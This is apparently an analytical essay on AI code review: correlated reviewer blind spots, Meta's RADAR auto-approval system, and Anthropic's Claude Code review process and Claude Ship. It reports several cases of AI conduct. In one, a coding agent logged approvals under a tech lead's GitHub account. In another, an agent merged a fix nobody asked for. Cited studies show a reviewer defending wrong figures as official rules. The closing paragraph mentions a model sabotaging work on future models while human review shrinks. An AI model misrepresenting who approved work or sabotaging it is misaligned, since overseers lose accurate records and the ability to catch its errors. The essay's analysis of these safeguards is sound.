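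In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed the same 65. The correlation between their misses is about 0.3. GPT-5.4 caught 29 (31%) of the 94 errors that Claude missed.

Some of the mixed pair's advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors in a slightly smaller set, and the mixed pair's lead over them was not statistically significant. The 56.7% was also the best result for any mixed pair. Song repeated each review three times, but a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

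Working developers see something similar. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) responds to Anthropic's review process, in which every AI reviewer is Claude. The developer who wrote the post has Codex, Grok or Gemini review changes after Claude does. The developer's logs from September 20 to October 27, 2026 contain 51 reviews in which another company's model checked changes that Claude had already passed. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out, and another let one user read another user's files.

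The author calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark". Some of the 51 reviews cover the same change. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. The author also notes that Claude had reviewed at medium effort, that some bugs arrived in code added between the two reviews, and that a small model compiled the counts, which the author only spot-checked. Claude also decided which findings were real, and rejected about a quarter of them.

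The logs also don include a second Claude review for comparison, and one might have found some of the same bugs. The same author's tests on past changes give some reason to think it would not have. On one change, a Claude model failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while a Gemini model passed them every time. On another change, no model from any lab succeeded.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five models in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, and four found none of the performance bugs, such as code that makes a separate database query for every item in a list. The changed lines don't show whether the list is long enough to make this slow, but a developer who has worked with the database might know.

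Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted bugs that break the rules of particular industries. Four AI reviewers, two of them built on Anthropic's models, each read the code five times. None noticed a violation of a rule about which medical codes can serve as a patient's main diagnosis. Another bug swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught it every time, but Claude defended the wrong figures as the official rule in all five runs. Zietsman chose the bugs to demonstrate such gaps, so the results don't show how common they are.

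Some evidence points the other way. In *AACR-Bench* (2026), many of the valid review comments came from only one model, and just 11 came from three. This suggests that different reviewers can add a lot, although review comments include style advice as well as serious defects. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 models on code for designing computer chips. There was only one module on which all 12 models failed, and that was because its specification didn't match the reference answer. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs.

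False alarms were the bigger problem there. The 12 models rejected correct code 5.5 times as often as they missed a bug. A company with reviewers this good might gain more from reducing their false alarms than from adding another reviewer.

Most AI-written changes that get an AI review are reviewed by the same product that wrote them. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 public pull requests from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 that an AI agent had written and an AI had reviewed. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269. Some pull requests had both kinds of review.

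Two products can run on the same model, and one product can offer several models. The researchers had no record of which models were involved or which changes contained defects, and they say their data can't show whether AI authors and reviewers share blind spots. Three of four products left more comments per pull request on their own work than on that of other products, which is some evidence against their being more lenient with their own work. But the pull requests may have differed in size and difficulty.

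### A different model, a test or a person

A model from another lab is the cheapest of these checks to add. In the earlier cost example, human review broke even when a missed defect would cause a loss of $125,000. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 caught 31% of the missed defects. A second AI with that catch rate, at $3 per change, would break even at a loss of about $4,800.

Adding a second model would also weaken the case for human review, because fewer defects would be left to find. Even if the person still caught a fifth of those, the break-even loss would rise from $125,000 to about $181,000. The person would probably catch less than a fifth, since defects that two models have missed are likely to be harder to see. Human review might still be worth paying for on a change that could lose the company $1 million.

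Unlike an AI reviewer, a test compares what the program does with an answer that somebody has written down, so it doesn't matter whether the code looks convincing. In Zietsman's experiments, tests based on written rules caught every planted bug, including the ones that all the AI reviewers missed. Zietsman admits that the comparison was unfair, because whoever wrote the tests already knew where the bugs were, while a real team has to think of the rules before the bugs appear.

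Who writes the tests also matters. Zietsman cites research in which tests written by language models concentrated on the kinds of mistakes that models make and neglected others. Writing the rule down helps the AI reviewer too. In one early run, comments in the code happened to state the industry rule, and Zietsman had to remove them because the reviewer was just comparing the code with the comments.

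Formal proof is the strictest version of the same approach. A team writes a mathematical specification of what the code must do, and a proof checker, a program that applies fixed rules of logic, verifies a proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input. An AI can write the proof, because the checker rejects an invalid proof whichever model wrote it. This removes the problem of correlated reviewers for anything the specification covers. But if the specification is wrong, the proof only guarantees that the code is wrong in the same way. The online shop could prove that its refund calculation follows the stated rounding rule and still pay customers the wrong amount because someone had misread the contract.

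People are most useful for what the specification leaves out. A person who rereads the same lines as two AI reviewers will probably add little. Someone who knows things the models don't, such as what the customer asked for, should be less likely to miss the same defects as the AI. Companies could therefore pick the reviewer who knows the most about the situation, even if someone else is better at finding bugs. Some of that knowledge can also go into the specification or the AI's instructions, so the person doesn't have to supply it again for every change.

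For most code, a team could sensibly start by testing whatever it can state precisely, then add a second model if that model catches enough past defects to justify its false alarms. A person can then review the changes where they are likely to have relevant information that the models lack.

### One blind spot in many companies

The comparison so far has covered a single company, which cares how many defects get through its own review. When many companies rely on the same AI reviewer, it also matters whether they all fail at the same time.

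Suppose each of 1,000 companies has a 1% chance per year of merging a certain kind of security hole that its reviewer should have caught. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, about ten companies will merge the hole in a typical year. If all the companies use the same reviewer and it fails for everyone or for no one, none will merge it in most years, but about once a century all 1,000 will have it at once. The average is ten companies a year in both cases.

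The second case is still worse. If ten payment companies go down, customers can use others and there are enough security specialists to help with repairs, but if 1,000 go down together, customers may have no alternative and the specialists can't help everyone. Attackers also gain more from finding a hole when the same method works against many targets. Text that misleads one copy of an AI reviewer can mislead all the other copies too. When companies use different reviewers, one company may notice a problem that others have missed and warn them, which is less likely if all the reviewers miss the same defects.

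Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring. Each company ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 companies chose independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each company instead used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, around 20% got none. Some of those rejections may have been correct because the applicants were poorly qualified, but using different models still gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

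The example with 1,000 companies is an extreme case, because companies give their AI reviewers different instructions, and the same model can find a bug on one run and miss it on the next. People's mistakes also partly overlap, as Knight and Leveson showed, and a defect that people miss in a popular open-source library can reach thousands of companies. Once someone discovers a problem in a shared AI reviewer, its maker can correct it and every customer can scan their old code again, which is faster than retraining 1,000 separate teams.

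A company choosing a reviewer for itself has little reason to consider any of this. If it picks a less accurate model, its own code reviews get worse, while the benefit of variety goes mostly to everyone else. If every company picks the most accurate reviewer available, they may all end up with the same one.

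## Meta: automatic approval of low-risk changes

At Meta, a software system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) approves and merges some changes that no person has read. It selects changes that are unlikely to do harm and sends the rest to people, so it doesn't need an AI reviewer that can handle every change. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the changes RADAR reviewed caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes. Much of that gap, perhaps all of it, could come from the way RADAR selects its changes, so it doesn't prove that AI reviews code better than people do.

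Meta built RADAR because its engineers were producing code faster than their colleagues could review it. In one year, the amount of code in the average change merged by a person grew by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer per month grew by 51%, which works out to about three times as much code per developer. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

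### Predicting which changes will cause an incident

Before RADAR, Meta already had the Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Some teams used to stop merging during periods such as the holiday shopping week, when an incident would affect more users and fewer engineers would be around to fix it. The score allows safer changes to go ahead during such periods. Meta (2025) reports that during one partner event in 2024, engineers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked, with "minimal production impact".

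*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compares several versions of the score. The one in use at the time was a statistical formula based on facts about the change, such as how many files it touched, whether those files had been involved in an earlier incident, and how many changes the author had merged. The formula didn't use the code itself, so it might flag a change that only added comments to a risky file. The researchers also trained language models on past changes, each labelled by whether it had caused an incident.

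They tested the versions on 181,052 later changes, of which 305 (about one in 600) had caused incidents. This is how many of those 305 fell among the changes with the highest scores:

| | Riskiest 5% | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Statistical formula | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| Best language model | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

The score is a poor detector of bad changes. Even among the 5% of changes it rated riskiest, fewer than one in 100 caused an incident. The score is more useful for finding changes that probably don't need human review, since the half it rated safer contained only 11.5% of the incidents. Other companies are trying the same approach. At Amazon Prime Video, a risk model caught 78.8% of the risky changes in records from 2024, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), though the team had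 not yet tested it during a live event.

### How RADAR decides

RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Many automated changes at Meta come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit in many places, such as replacing an outdated function. If a codemod follows fixed rules, engineers vet it once, and RADAR can then approve everything it produces without scoring each change for risk or having an AI review it. If a codemod uses a language model, its output varies, so every change goes through the full set of checks.

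Other automated changes come from RACER, Meta's coding agent. RACER follows "runbooks", written instructions for one type of task, such as deleting unused code. RADAR merges changes from a runbook only if, over the previous 60 days, the runbook has had no incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people, and enough merged changes to judge it by. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes, and Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code.

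Fixed rules then prevent RADAR from approving changes to open-source code, code that already requires additional reviews, or code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US financial reporting law under which companies must control who approves changes. For changes written by people, RADAR also excludes unfinished work, anything a reviewer has already rejected, and files whose type or location is listed as sensitive.

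A change that gets this far must have a low enough risk score. The limit depends on the source:

| Source of the change | Risk score required | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | None | No |
| Runbook with a strong safety record | Safest 50% | Yes |
| Other AI sources | Safest 20% | Yes |
| Person | Safest 5% | Yes |

The strictest limit applies to people, probably because a person could have written anything, while an approved runbook repeats one narrow task and has a record to judge it by. These are the usual limits, but each part of the company can choose its own. One part has relaxed the limit for automated changes so far that the score no longer filters them, and it relies on the AI reviewer instead.

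The AI reviewer is a language model that sorts each part of a change into categories. The safe ones include formatting, comments, new tests, the removal of unused code, and restructuring that doesn't alter the program's behaviour. Signs of risk include logic errors, security holes, slow code, and changes that would take a lot of effort to review. The AI approves a change only if every part is safe, it finds no sign of risk, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't show how often the model is wrong when it reports an 8, so the number is hard to interpret. They also write that the AI can approve a change to the program's behaviour if it considers the change correct and low-risk, so "safe" is broader than the list suggests.

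Automated tests provide a further check. If an automated change passes every check, RADAR waits for a set period before merging it, during which a person can still reject it. If it fails at any stage, it goes to a human reviewer as usual.

### Veto periods and deferred review

The waiting period is only useful if somebody looks at the change. Adams and colleagues don't say how long it lasts or how many changes people stopped. It's hard to believe that anyone reads every change when the daily limit for a single runbook can be as high as 2,000.

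If a change written by a person passes the checks, its author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it later, which Meta calls deferred review. RADAR may then waive the later review if the change meets stricter criteria, which the researchers don't list. Authors can always choose to wait for a person to review the change before merging it.

Unlike in a veto period, a person has to make a decision in deferred review, though users may already be running the change by then. The defects found in deferred reviews could also give a rough idea of what people add, since the AI has already approved each change. A reviewer might read less carefully once the code has merged, so the estimate would probably be too low. Adams and colleagues don't report how many deferred reviews took place or what the reviewers found.

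For human-written changes, Meta also requires the author to belong to an on-call rotation, the group that takes turns responding when software fails, and interns must have worked there for at least 60 days. The developers of PyTorch, an open-source toolkit for building AI models that began at Meta, had used RADAR inside the company and liked its approvals. They describe it as "predicated on trust of the author". In May, PyTorch (2026) announced plans for a public version that would approve changes only from maintainers who already had the right to approve other people's changes to the same files. That version, GreenLight, now approves maintainers' pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

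Restricting GreenLight to trusted people keeps strangers from getting code past an AI reviewer, but a maintainer can still merge their own work without a colleague's agreement. PyTorch's May guidelines required the author to read every line of AI-written code in the main repository, so under those rules the author must still read the code even though GreenLight removes the need for a second reader.

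### The reported results

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and it was reviewing up to 25,000 a day. Its approval rate at that point was 60.31%. Changes it had reviewed were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

Adams and colleagues calculated both rates from the changes RADAR reviewed rather than the ones it merged, and more than 200,000 reviewed changes didn't merge through RADAR. If they counted only the incidents and reverts caused by changes RADAR had merged, dividing by all reviewed changes makes the rates look better than they were. In that case, the revert rate per merged change would be just over half that of other changes, and the incident rate about one thirty-first. If they also counted incidents and reverts from changes that RADAR had turned down and people had later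 merged, the rates reflect both automatic and human decisions.

The paper also reports that Meta loosened a risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and that safety remained stable. But it gives only incident and revert totals for the whole rollout, not rates before and after the change, so a rise in incidents after Meta loosened the limit could be hidden. It gives the approval rate only for the later period, so readers can't see how much Meta gained from the looser limit.

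Adams and colleagues write that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", which can't be literally true because a 100% reduction would already bring the time down to zero. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took 330% longer, which would make RADAR's time about 77% shorter, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would make it about 70% shorter. The paper also reports a more believable 35% reduction in the median time that changes spent in review. Even that reduction isn't entirely due to RADAR, because small routine changes tend to close quickly whoever reviews them.

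### How much the selection could explain

Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident. Then 60 of the 1,000 flagged changes (6%) would cause one, compared with 40 of the 9,000 unflagged changes (0.44%). Before review, a flagged change is therefore 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one.

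If a company let a machine approve all the unflagged changes without reading them, and gave the flagged ones to people whose reviews made no difference, the machine's incident rate would still be 13.5 times lower than the people's, even though its reviews were worthless.

The older test data from Abreu and colleagues show a smaller effect. With their best model, changes in the safer half were 7.7 times less likely to cause an incident than those in the riskier half. To reach RADAR's figure of 50, the rest of the selection process would have to make the chosen changes about 6.5 times safer again. That seems possible, because many AI sources have to meet the stricter 20% limit, runbooks become ineligible after a single incident, and the AI reviewer favours changes such as comments and formatting, which can hardly cause an incident.

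Expanding RADAR also makes it look better relative to human review, because each safe change it handles leaves people with a riskier mix. If RADAR handled the safer half of all changes, the incident rate among the rest would rise from about one in 600 to one in 340, even if human reviewers worked as well as before.

The gap in revert rates is much smaller, which also hints that selection matters. Meta trained the risk score to predict incidents, so choosing changes by that score should reduce incidents more than reverts. This pattern could have other causes, though, since engineers sometimes revert a harmless change as a precaution.

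Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random and that their comparison doesn't establish cause and effect. They are less cautious in their abstract, where they conclude that automation can reduce the review bottleneck "without compromising production safety". The evidence supports a narrower claim, that Meta can identify many changes that rarely cause incidents when software approves them. That may be enough for a company that wants to reduce its review queue. The evidence doesn't show whether the AI reviewer found defects that people would have missed, or whether the changes had few defects to begin with.

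### What the footnote on incidents means

According to a footnote on what a human reviewer would have added, experts examined all the incidents by hand, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer".

Adams and colleagues probably mean that, in the experts' opinion, no human reviewer would have noticed the problems. The literal reading, that no reviewer had noticed them, would mean little because RADAR exists to merge changes without waiting for a reviewer. If they do mean that no reviewer would have noticed, the human conditional catch rate for these incidents was zero, and a human merge gate would have prevented none of them.

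The paper doesn't report how many incidents there were. If other changes caused incidents at the rate Abreu and colleagues found in 2023, one fiftieth of that rate would be about one incident per 30,000 changes, or roughly 18 incidents among all the changes RADAR reviewed. This is only a guess, since the 2023 rate came from one part of the company. With 18 incidents, people who could catch 15% of such defects would still have about a 5% chance of catching none.

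The experts also knew that each change had caused an incident, and they worked from an unstated standard. Hindsight usually makes a mistake look more obvious, which would make their verdict more convincing. But they were judging a system their own company had built. A fairer check would give reviewers a mix of harmless changes and changes that caused incidents, without telling them which were which.

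The footnote also does not show that RADAR does better than people. Like Sashiko's test, it does not report how many defects human reviewers catch in similar changes before they merge. It does not cover smaller bugs or the changes that engineers reverted, either.

### An experiment that would separate selection from review

Meta has already run a randomised trial of human review, but on high-risk changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes the trial, which covered 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. About half went through the normal process. For the rest, the system added a recommended reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without resolving the risk. Authors could ignore the warning if they gave a reason.

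Authors abandoned 13% more changes under the new process, and 9.56% more changes ended up below the high-risk limit. Reviewers left 6% more comments, while the time from publishing a change to merging it rose by only 0.45%. Reviewers' active reading time rose by just 1%, surprisingly little for an additional person, so some of the benefit may have come from the warning, which gave authors a reason to reconsider their own work.

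The researchers didn't measure whether the new process prevented incidents. A lower risk score at the end is encouraging, but it is the model's prediction, and an author could lower it without making the code safer. The trial does show that Meta can randomise its review process for thousands of real changes.

It could do the same for the changes RADAR approves, by randomly choosing which ones merge straight away and which also need a person's approval. Both groups would have passed the same checks, so any lasting difference in incidents or reverts would come from the human review. Researchers would have to count every change in its original group, even if a reviewer blocked it, and check whether the blocked changes were defective. In a third group, people would make the merge decision without seeing the AI's verdict, which would show whether people or the AI did better on the same kind of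 change.

Incidents are so rare that it would take months or years to measure how much human review reduces them. At one incident per 30,000 changes, Meta would need about 2.8 million approved changes to detect reliably whether human review cuts incidents in half. Collecting that many would take six months at RADAR's highest reported volume, and people would have to review half of them. Detecting a reduction of one fifth would take nearly four years.

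A smaller study could measure more common outcomes, such as reverts or bugs that someone later has to fix. Meta could also ask experienced engineers to review a random sample of approved changes, mixed with others that contain planted defects. If they caught most of the planted defects but found nothing serious in 3,000 approved changes, serious defects that people can see would be rare among RADAR's approvals.

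Until Meta runs such a study, the best argument for RADAR is its low absolute incident rate, rather than the comparison with human-reviewed changes. At one incident per 30,000 changes, a reviewer who could prevent a fifth of incidents would have to review 150,000 changes to prevent one. At the invented cost of $50 per change used earlier, that would cost $7.5 million, or a little under $5 million if the incident rate should be based on merged changes. Some incidents at Meta may cost that much, but human review of every low-risk change would be an expensive way to prevent them.

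The calculation leaves out the loss of shared knowledge. Adams and colleagues write that a network analysis found this loss acceptable so far, because RADAR handles different changes from the ones people usually review. They don't present the analysis, and they warn that the balance may shift as RADAR takes on more. A colleague probably learns very little from reviewing the deletion of unused code, but could learn a good deal from reviewing a change to how a product works.

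## Anthropic: a classifier decides how many people must approve

At Meta, a change either qualifies for automatic approval or goes to a person. On the Anthropic team that builds Claude Code, an AI classifier reads each change and requires approval from zero, one or two people. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. In an October 15, 2026 post, Wang and two colleagues explain that the team kept review but moved "most of the reading to machines".

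They give volume as the reason. In May, Anthropic (2026) merged about 2,500 changes a day into its main shared repository, and by September it was merging over 30,000. The second figure may describe a busy day better than a typical one. The company's daily chart, reproduced in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026), shows about 17,000 in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. Still, reviewing 30,000 changes a day at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, the full-time work of more than 300 people. Claude Code has a separate repository, but its developers face the same pressure.

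### From the author's machine to the user

The checks start before anyone opens a pull request. Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, which flags common mistakes. The team gives Claude something to check its work against, such as a screenshot of the intended design, and asks it to show the output. A second agent then reads the change without having seen the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code, so it doesn't start from the first agent's reasons for thinking the code is right, although both agents are Claude.

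Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the approved findings appear on the pull request in order of severity. Voting mostly reduces false alarms. Suppose three agents vote on each finding, and each accepts 80% of the real bugs and 20% of the false alarms. If they judge independently, a majority vote keeps about 90% of the real bugs and 10% of the false alarms. Copies of the same model won't judge independently, so the actual gain is smaller, and voting can't recover a bug that no agent reported.

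A separate AI review covers security. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge, as a failed test does, even if people like the change. By contrast, as of August, Anthropic documented the findings of Code Review, its product for customers, as comments that neither approve nor block a change.

The classifier then decides how many people must approve. This may be the most important AI judgement in the process, because a change that it wrongly rates as harmless may get no human review. The classifier and the AI reviewers could also fail together, because if Claude misunderstands what a change does, it may both miss the bug and underestimate the risk. The changes that most need human review could then be less likely to get it.

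Fixed rules help here, since the location of a file doesn't depend on a model's judgement. paddo lists billing, the auto-updater and the files that control CI among the paths that always need a person. Mistakes there are also hard to undo. A billing error takes customers' money. If a release breaks the auto-updater, the team may have no easy way to send users a fix. A bad change to the CI files could switch off the checks that protect every later change.

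Approved changes wait in a merge queue, where the checks run again on the latest version of the code, because two changes that work separately can fail together. After the merge, a change is usually controlled by a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees get the change first, then users who have chosen the latest version, and later those on the stable version. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems and can turn off the flag, revert the change or merge a fix.

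All this limits the damage from most defects but doesn't eliminate it. Claude Code runs commands on its users' computers, and a rollback at Anthropic can't restore a file that a faulty version has already deleted.

### Keeping the AI reviewer useful

Two agents can trade fixes and reviews indefinitely, because every fix adds new code for the reviewer to criticise. One of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. paddo reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team also found a reviewer spending most of its effort on code that predated the change.

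Anthropic's engineers had a similar experience when they replaced the company's system for storing code. In a passage Willison quotes, they call adversarial review, in which one agent tries to find fault with another's work, "incredibly effective" but sometimes "myopic". Skilled engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of the system to address hypothetical concerns.

The cap can miss real bugs that later rounds would find. paddo has no cap, and reviews of one large change kept finding refund bugs round after round. Many were real, though some may have come from the previous round's fixes. When bugs keep appearing, the design is probably at fault, and it makes sense to send the problem back to the author instead of patching it a fourth time.

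The team also turns every past incident into a test for the reviewer. If someone changes the reviewer's instructions, tools or model, the new version must score higher on these tests or the team drops it. This is better than what most teams do, and paddo admits never having scored the reviewers in a similar set-up. But the tests have the same gap as Sashiko's, because they cover only bugs that got through. A reviewer could score higher on them while getting worse at finding bugs it used to catch. It could also raise its score by reporting more problems of every kind, unless the team also counts false alarms.

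### At most one person, who may be the author

Many companies set a minimum number of human approvals, but the Claude Code team is trying to reduce the number. Wang and colleagues want most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved and no rise in reverts or incidents. That person can be the pull request's author, so a change can meet the goal even if only the developer who asked Claude for it has looked at it.

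To track progress, the team measures how many people approve each pull request, how many comments people leave and how long a change waits for a person. It looks at the 95th percentile of approvals as well as the median, to see whether a few changes still need approval from several people. It also monitors reverts and incidents. If they rise, the team writes, "we haven't saved human time, we've only moved it".

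An agent's approval never counts as a person's. This makes no difference in the lowest tier, where no person has to approve a change. But if a change needs two people, two people have to approve it. The rule keeps the record accurate, so anyone who investigates an incident can see how many people approved the change.

Without such a rule, even the people involved may lose track of which approvals were a person's decision. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises an audit at the financial technology startup Bashi AI by its technical lead, Adam Manji. While the startup required a second person to approve each merge, a coding agent submitted all 86 approvals that Manji's GitHub account gave to the engineers' changes. Of 263 merges, 71 (27%) had no other approval. GitHub recorded every approval as Manji's, and he had kept no record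 of which ones he had decided on himself and which the agent had. A rule like Anthropic's therefore works only if agents have their own accounts and can't use a person's.

### What the results can show

From June to September, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, while the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. The post gives both figures only as "more than", so the total number of reverts could have risen or fallen. For example, if 1,000 merges led to 50 reverts in June, 2,000 merges at a 40% lower rate would lead to 60.

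The revert rate also misses some failures, such as when a new feature causes problems and an engineer turns off its flag instead of reverting the change. The rate can also fall because agents split the same work into smaller changes, each less likely to need reverting.

The larger problem is that the models improved during the same months. Willison's chart marks the public release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, Sonnet 5 on June 30, Opus 5 on July 24, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic's engineers may have had them earlier. Willison guesses that the Fable and Mythos models were a key reason the company produced code faster. A better model should also write fewer defects and find more of those that remain, whatever the approval rules are.

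This weakens the guardrail. Suppose better models alone would have halved the revert rate, and cutting human review had raised it by a fifth. The rate would still have fallen by 40% (0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6), and nobody would have noticed that the missing reviews were causing reverts. The team compares its revert rate with an earlier one, but it needs to know what the rate would have been with more human review. Like Meta, it could find out with a randomised trial of human review.

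After Anthropic introduced AI review, the share of pull requests that received useful comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to 凤凰网's *Claude能自己批代码了！8个月前还说那是人的事* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Many of the changes that previously received no useful comments may simply have been small, as at Google, but the human review that AI partly replaced doesn't seem to have been very demanding. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the product's launch announcement in March, described review as a bottleneck after the company's output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year. Its customers reported that many changes were skimmed rather than read closely.

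So the results are good evidence that a team can merge far more AI-written code without more of it going wrong, but we can learn little from them about what the human approvals contributed.

### Owning code that nobody has read

The team's rule is "You land it, you own it". Whoever merges a change is responsible for it, even if Claude wrote every line. GitHub has asked for more. It has told developers that responsibility for AI-generated code "means understanding what it does", so a developer who merges code without understanding it has already failed in that responsibility.

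People do answer for work they haven't inspected. A restaurant owner answers for meals they never tasted, which seems fair because they choose the cooks, set the standards and can close the kitchen. A developer on the Claude Code team has comparable control, as does someone who submits an AI-written kernel patch, and the Claude Code developer can also undo the change after merging it.

Owning code in this sense means being ready to repair it and having the power to stop it. Someone can own code this way without being able to spot a mistake beforehand, which takes some knowledge of the change. An author can get that knowledge by reading the code or by trying the feature. Trying a menu or a keyboard shortcut for ten minutes may be more informative than reading its code, but trying out a permission check that fails only in rare cases would probably reveal nothing.

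The rule is harder to apply when agents start work themselves. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, describes an issue that Cat, a member of the Claude Code team, hadn't got round to fixing. A teammate's Claude saw this and fixed it, and Cat found out only when her own Claude noticed that the change had been merged. Under the rule, the teammate is responsible for the fix. That is fair if the teammate asked for it or checked it. But if the agent was acting on a standing instruction, the teammate might first hear of the change when it broke something. They would then be answering for their decision to let an agent merge code at all, which is much broader than approving one fix.

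Wang and colleagues also claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, and according to InfoQ's headline, practitioners are testing whether anyone needs one. Nobody could hold the whole Linux kernel in their head either, but development still works because each area has maintainers who know it well. The risk is that no person will understand some part of Claude Code, and the new process makes this more likely. When a colleague had to review each change, at least two people had some reason to learn what it did. When the author is the only person involved, only one person may understand the change, or none if the author didn't read it.

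The team recognises the problem, since Wang and colleagues count shared understanding as the second of code review's two jobs. Claude can also explain any part of the code on request, which may be more useful than a colleague's memory of an old change. But someone who knows nothing about the code can't tell when the explanation is wrong. And if a failure takes Claude offline, the engineers lose the tool they would normally use to understand what went wrong. For each important part of a program, a team could ask whether anyone could repair it without AI.

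### What Claude Ship leaves to people

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of three agents that brings much of this process to its customers. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how they divide the work. Code Review looks for bugs. PR Steward fixes failed checks, resolves conflicts with other changes and responds to comments, but can't approve or merge anything. After each update, it explains what it changed and how to undo it. Claude Approvals applies the team's policy on who must approve a change, and can approve the change itself if the policy allows.

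A developer can start with one command, `/ship`. Claude then opens the pull request, reviews it, fixes the findings it judges valid and watches for new problems for up to seven days (Osmani, 2026, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*). The developer's permissions and the repository's rules determine whether the code can be merged. 凤凰网 compares Claude to a hired driver who takes the car as far as the garage but can't decide whether the door opens. According to that article's headline, though, approval was supposed to be a human job eight months earlier.

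Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the product's documentation, calls each required person a "seat". A policy might set two seats for billing code and one for test data that has passed Code Review. If several rules apply to a change, the strictest one wins. The documentation is frank about how a change can merge with less human review than a team might expect:

| How the team has set it up | Who may have looked at a merged change |
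|---|---|
| One seat | Only the author |
| No seats, and a bot wrote the change | No person |
| GitHub requires one approval and Claude may give it | Only the author and Claude |
| Claude may approve without a Code Review first | Only the author, and no AI reviewer |

In the third row, Claude's approval counts as the one GitHub requires. The Claude Code team doesn't let an agent replace a person this way, so customers who want the same rule have to set it up themselves. Anthropic's training course tells teams to require approval from a code owner. The policy also doesn't block anything until an administrator makes its check required in GitHub.

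People therefore still write the policy, decide who may merge and review whatever the policy reserves for them. They make fewer decisions, but each one affects more changes. A badly written rule lets through every bad change it covers until someone notices, so the policy file may deserve stricter review than any of the code. As a precaution, Claude Approvals reads the policy from the main branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules for its own approval, and `/ship` refuses to commit changes to the folder that contains the policy. But anyone with permission to merge a policy file can switch the system on, so a careful team would require two people to approve changes to that file.

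Anthropic recommends that most customers begin in observe-only mode, in which Claude Approvals reports what it would decide but doesn't enforce it. While people are still checking everything, a team can measure the value of human review by counting the changes that Claude would have approved but a person stopped for a good reason. If there are none after several hundred changes to test data, the team can probably stop requiring human review there, but if there are several in the payment code, it should keep human review for payments.

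### When the company makes the model

When Anthropic launched Code Review in March, one user objected that having Claude both write and review the code "does not even meet minimum safety standard" (InfoQ, 2026). That is too harsh for a process that also includes tests, staged releases and human review of the risky parts. But Claude can still miss the same problems when reviewing code as when writing it, and Anthropic has a commercial reason not to add another company's model, because it wants to show that Claude is enough. Its figures on reverts also help to sell Claude Ship.

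Anthropic's costs are also unusual, because it pays only for the computing its reviews use. InfoQ reported that a review costs customers $15–25 and takes about 20 minutes. At that price, a customer who reviewed 30,000 changes a day would pay $450,000 to $750,000 daily, so Anthropic's process may make less sense for a company that has to buy every review. Unlike its customers, Anthropic can also train its next model to catch a kind of bug that Claude keeps missing.

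The most serious difference is that some of Anthropic's code goes into building and testing future versions of Claude. In its published risk reports, the company has considered whether a model might sabotage its work. Human review is an obvious safeguard against that, but it covers a shrinking share of the code as AI takes over the reading. Any safety argument that relies on human review must account for how much code people now review.

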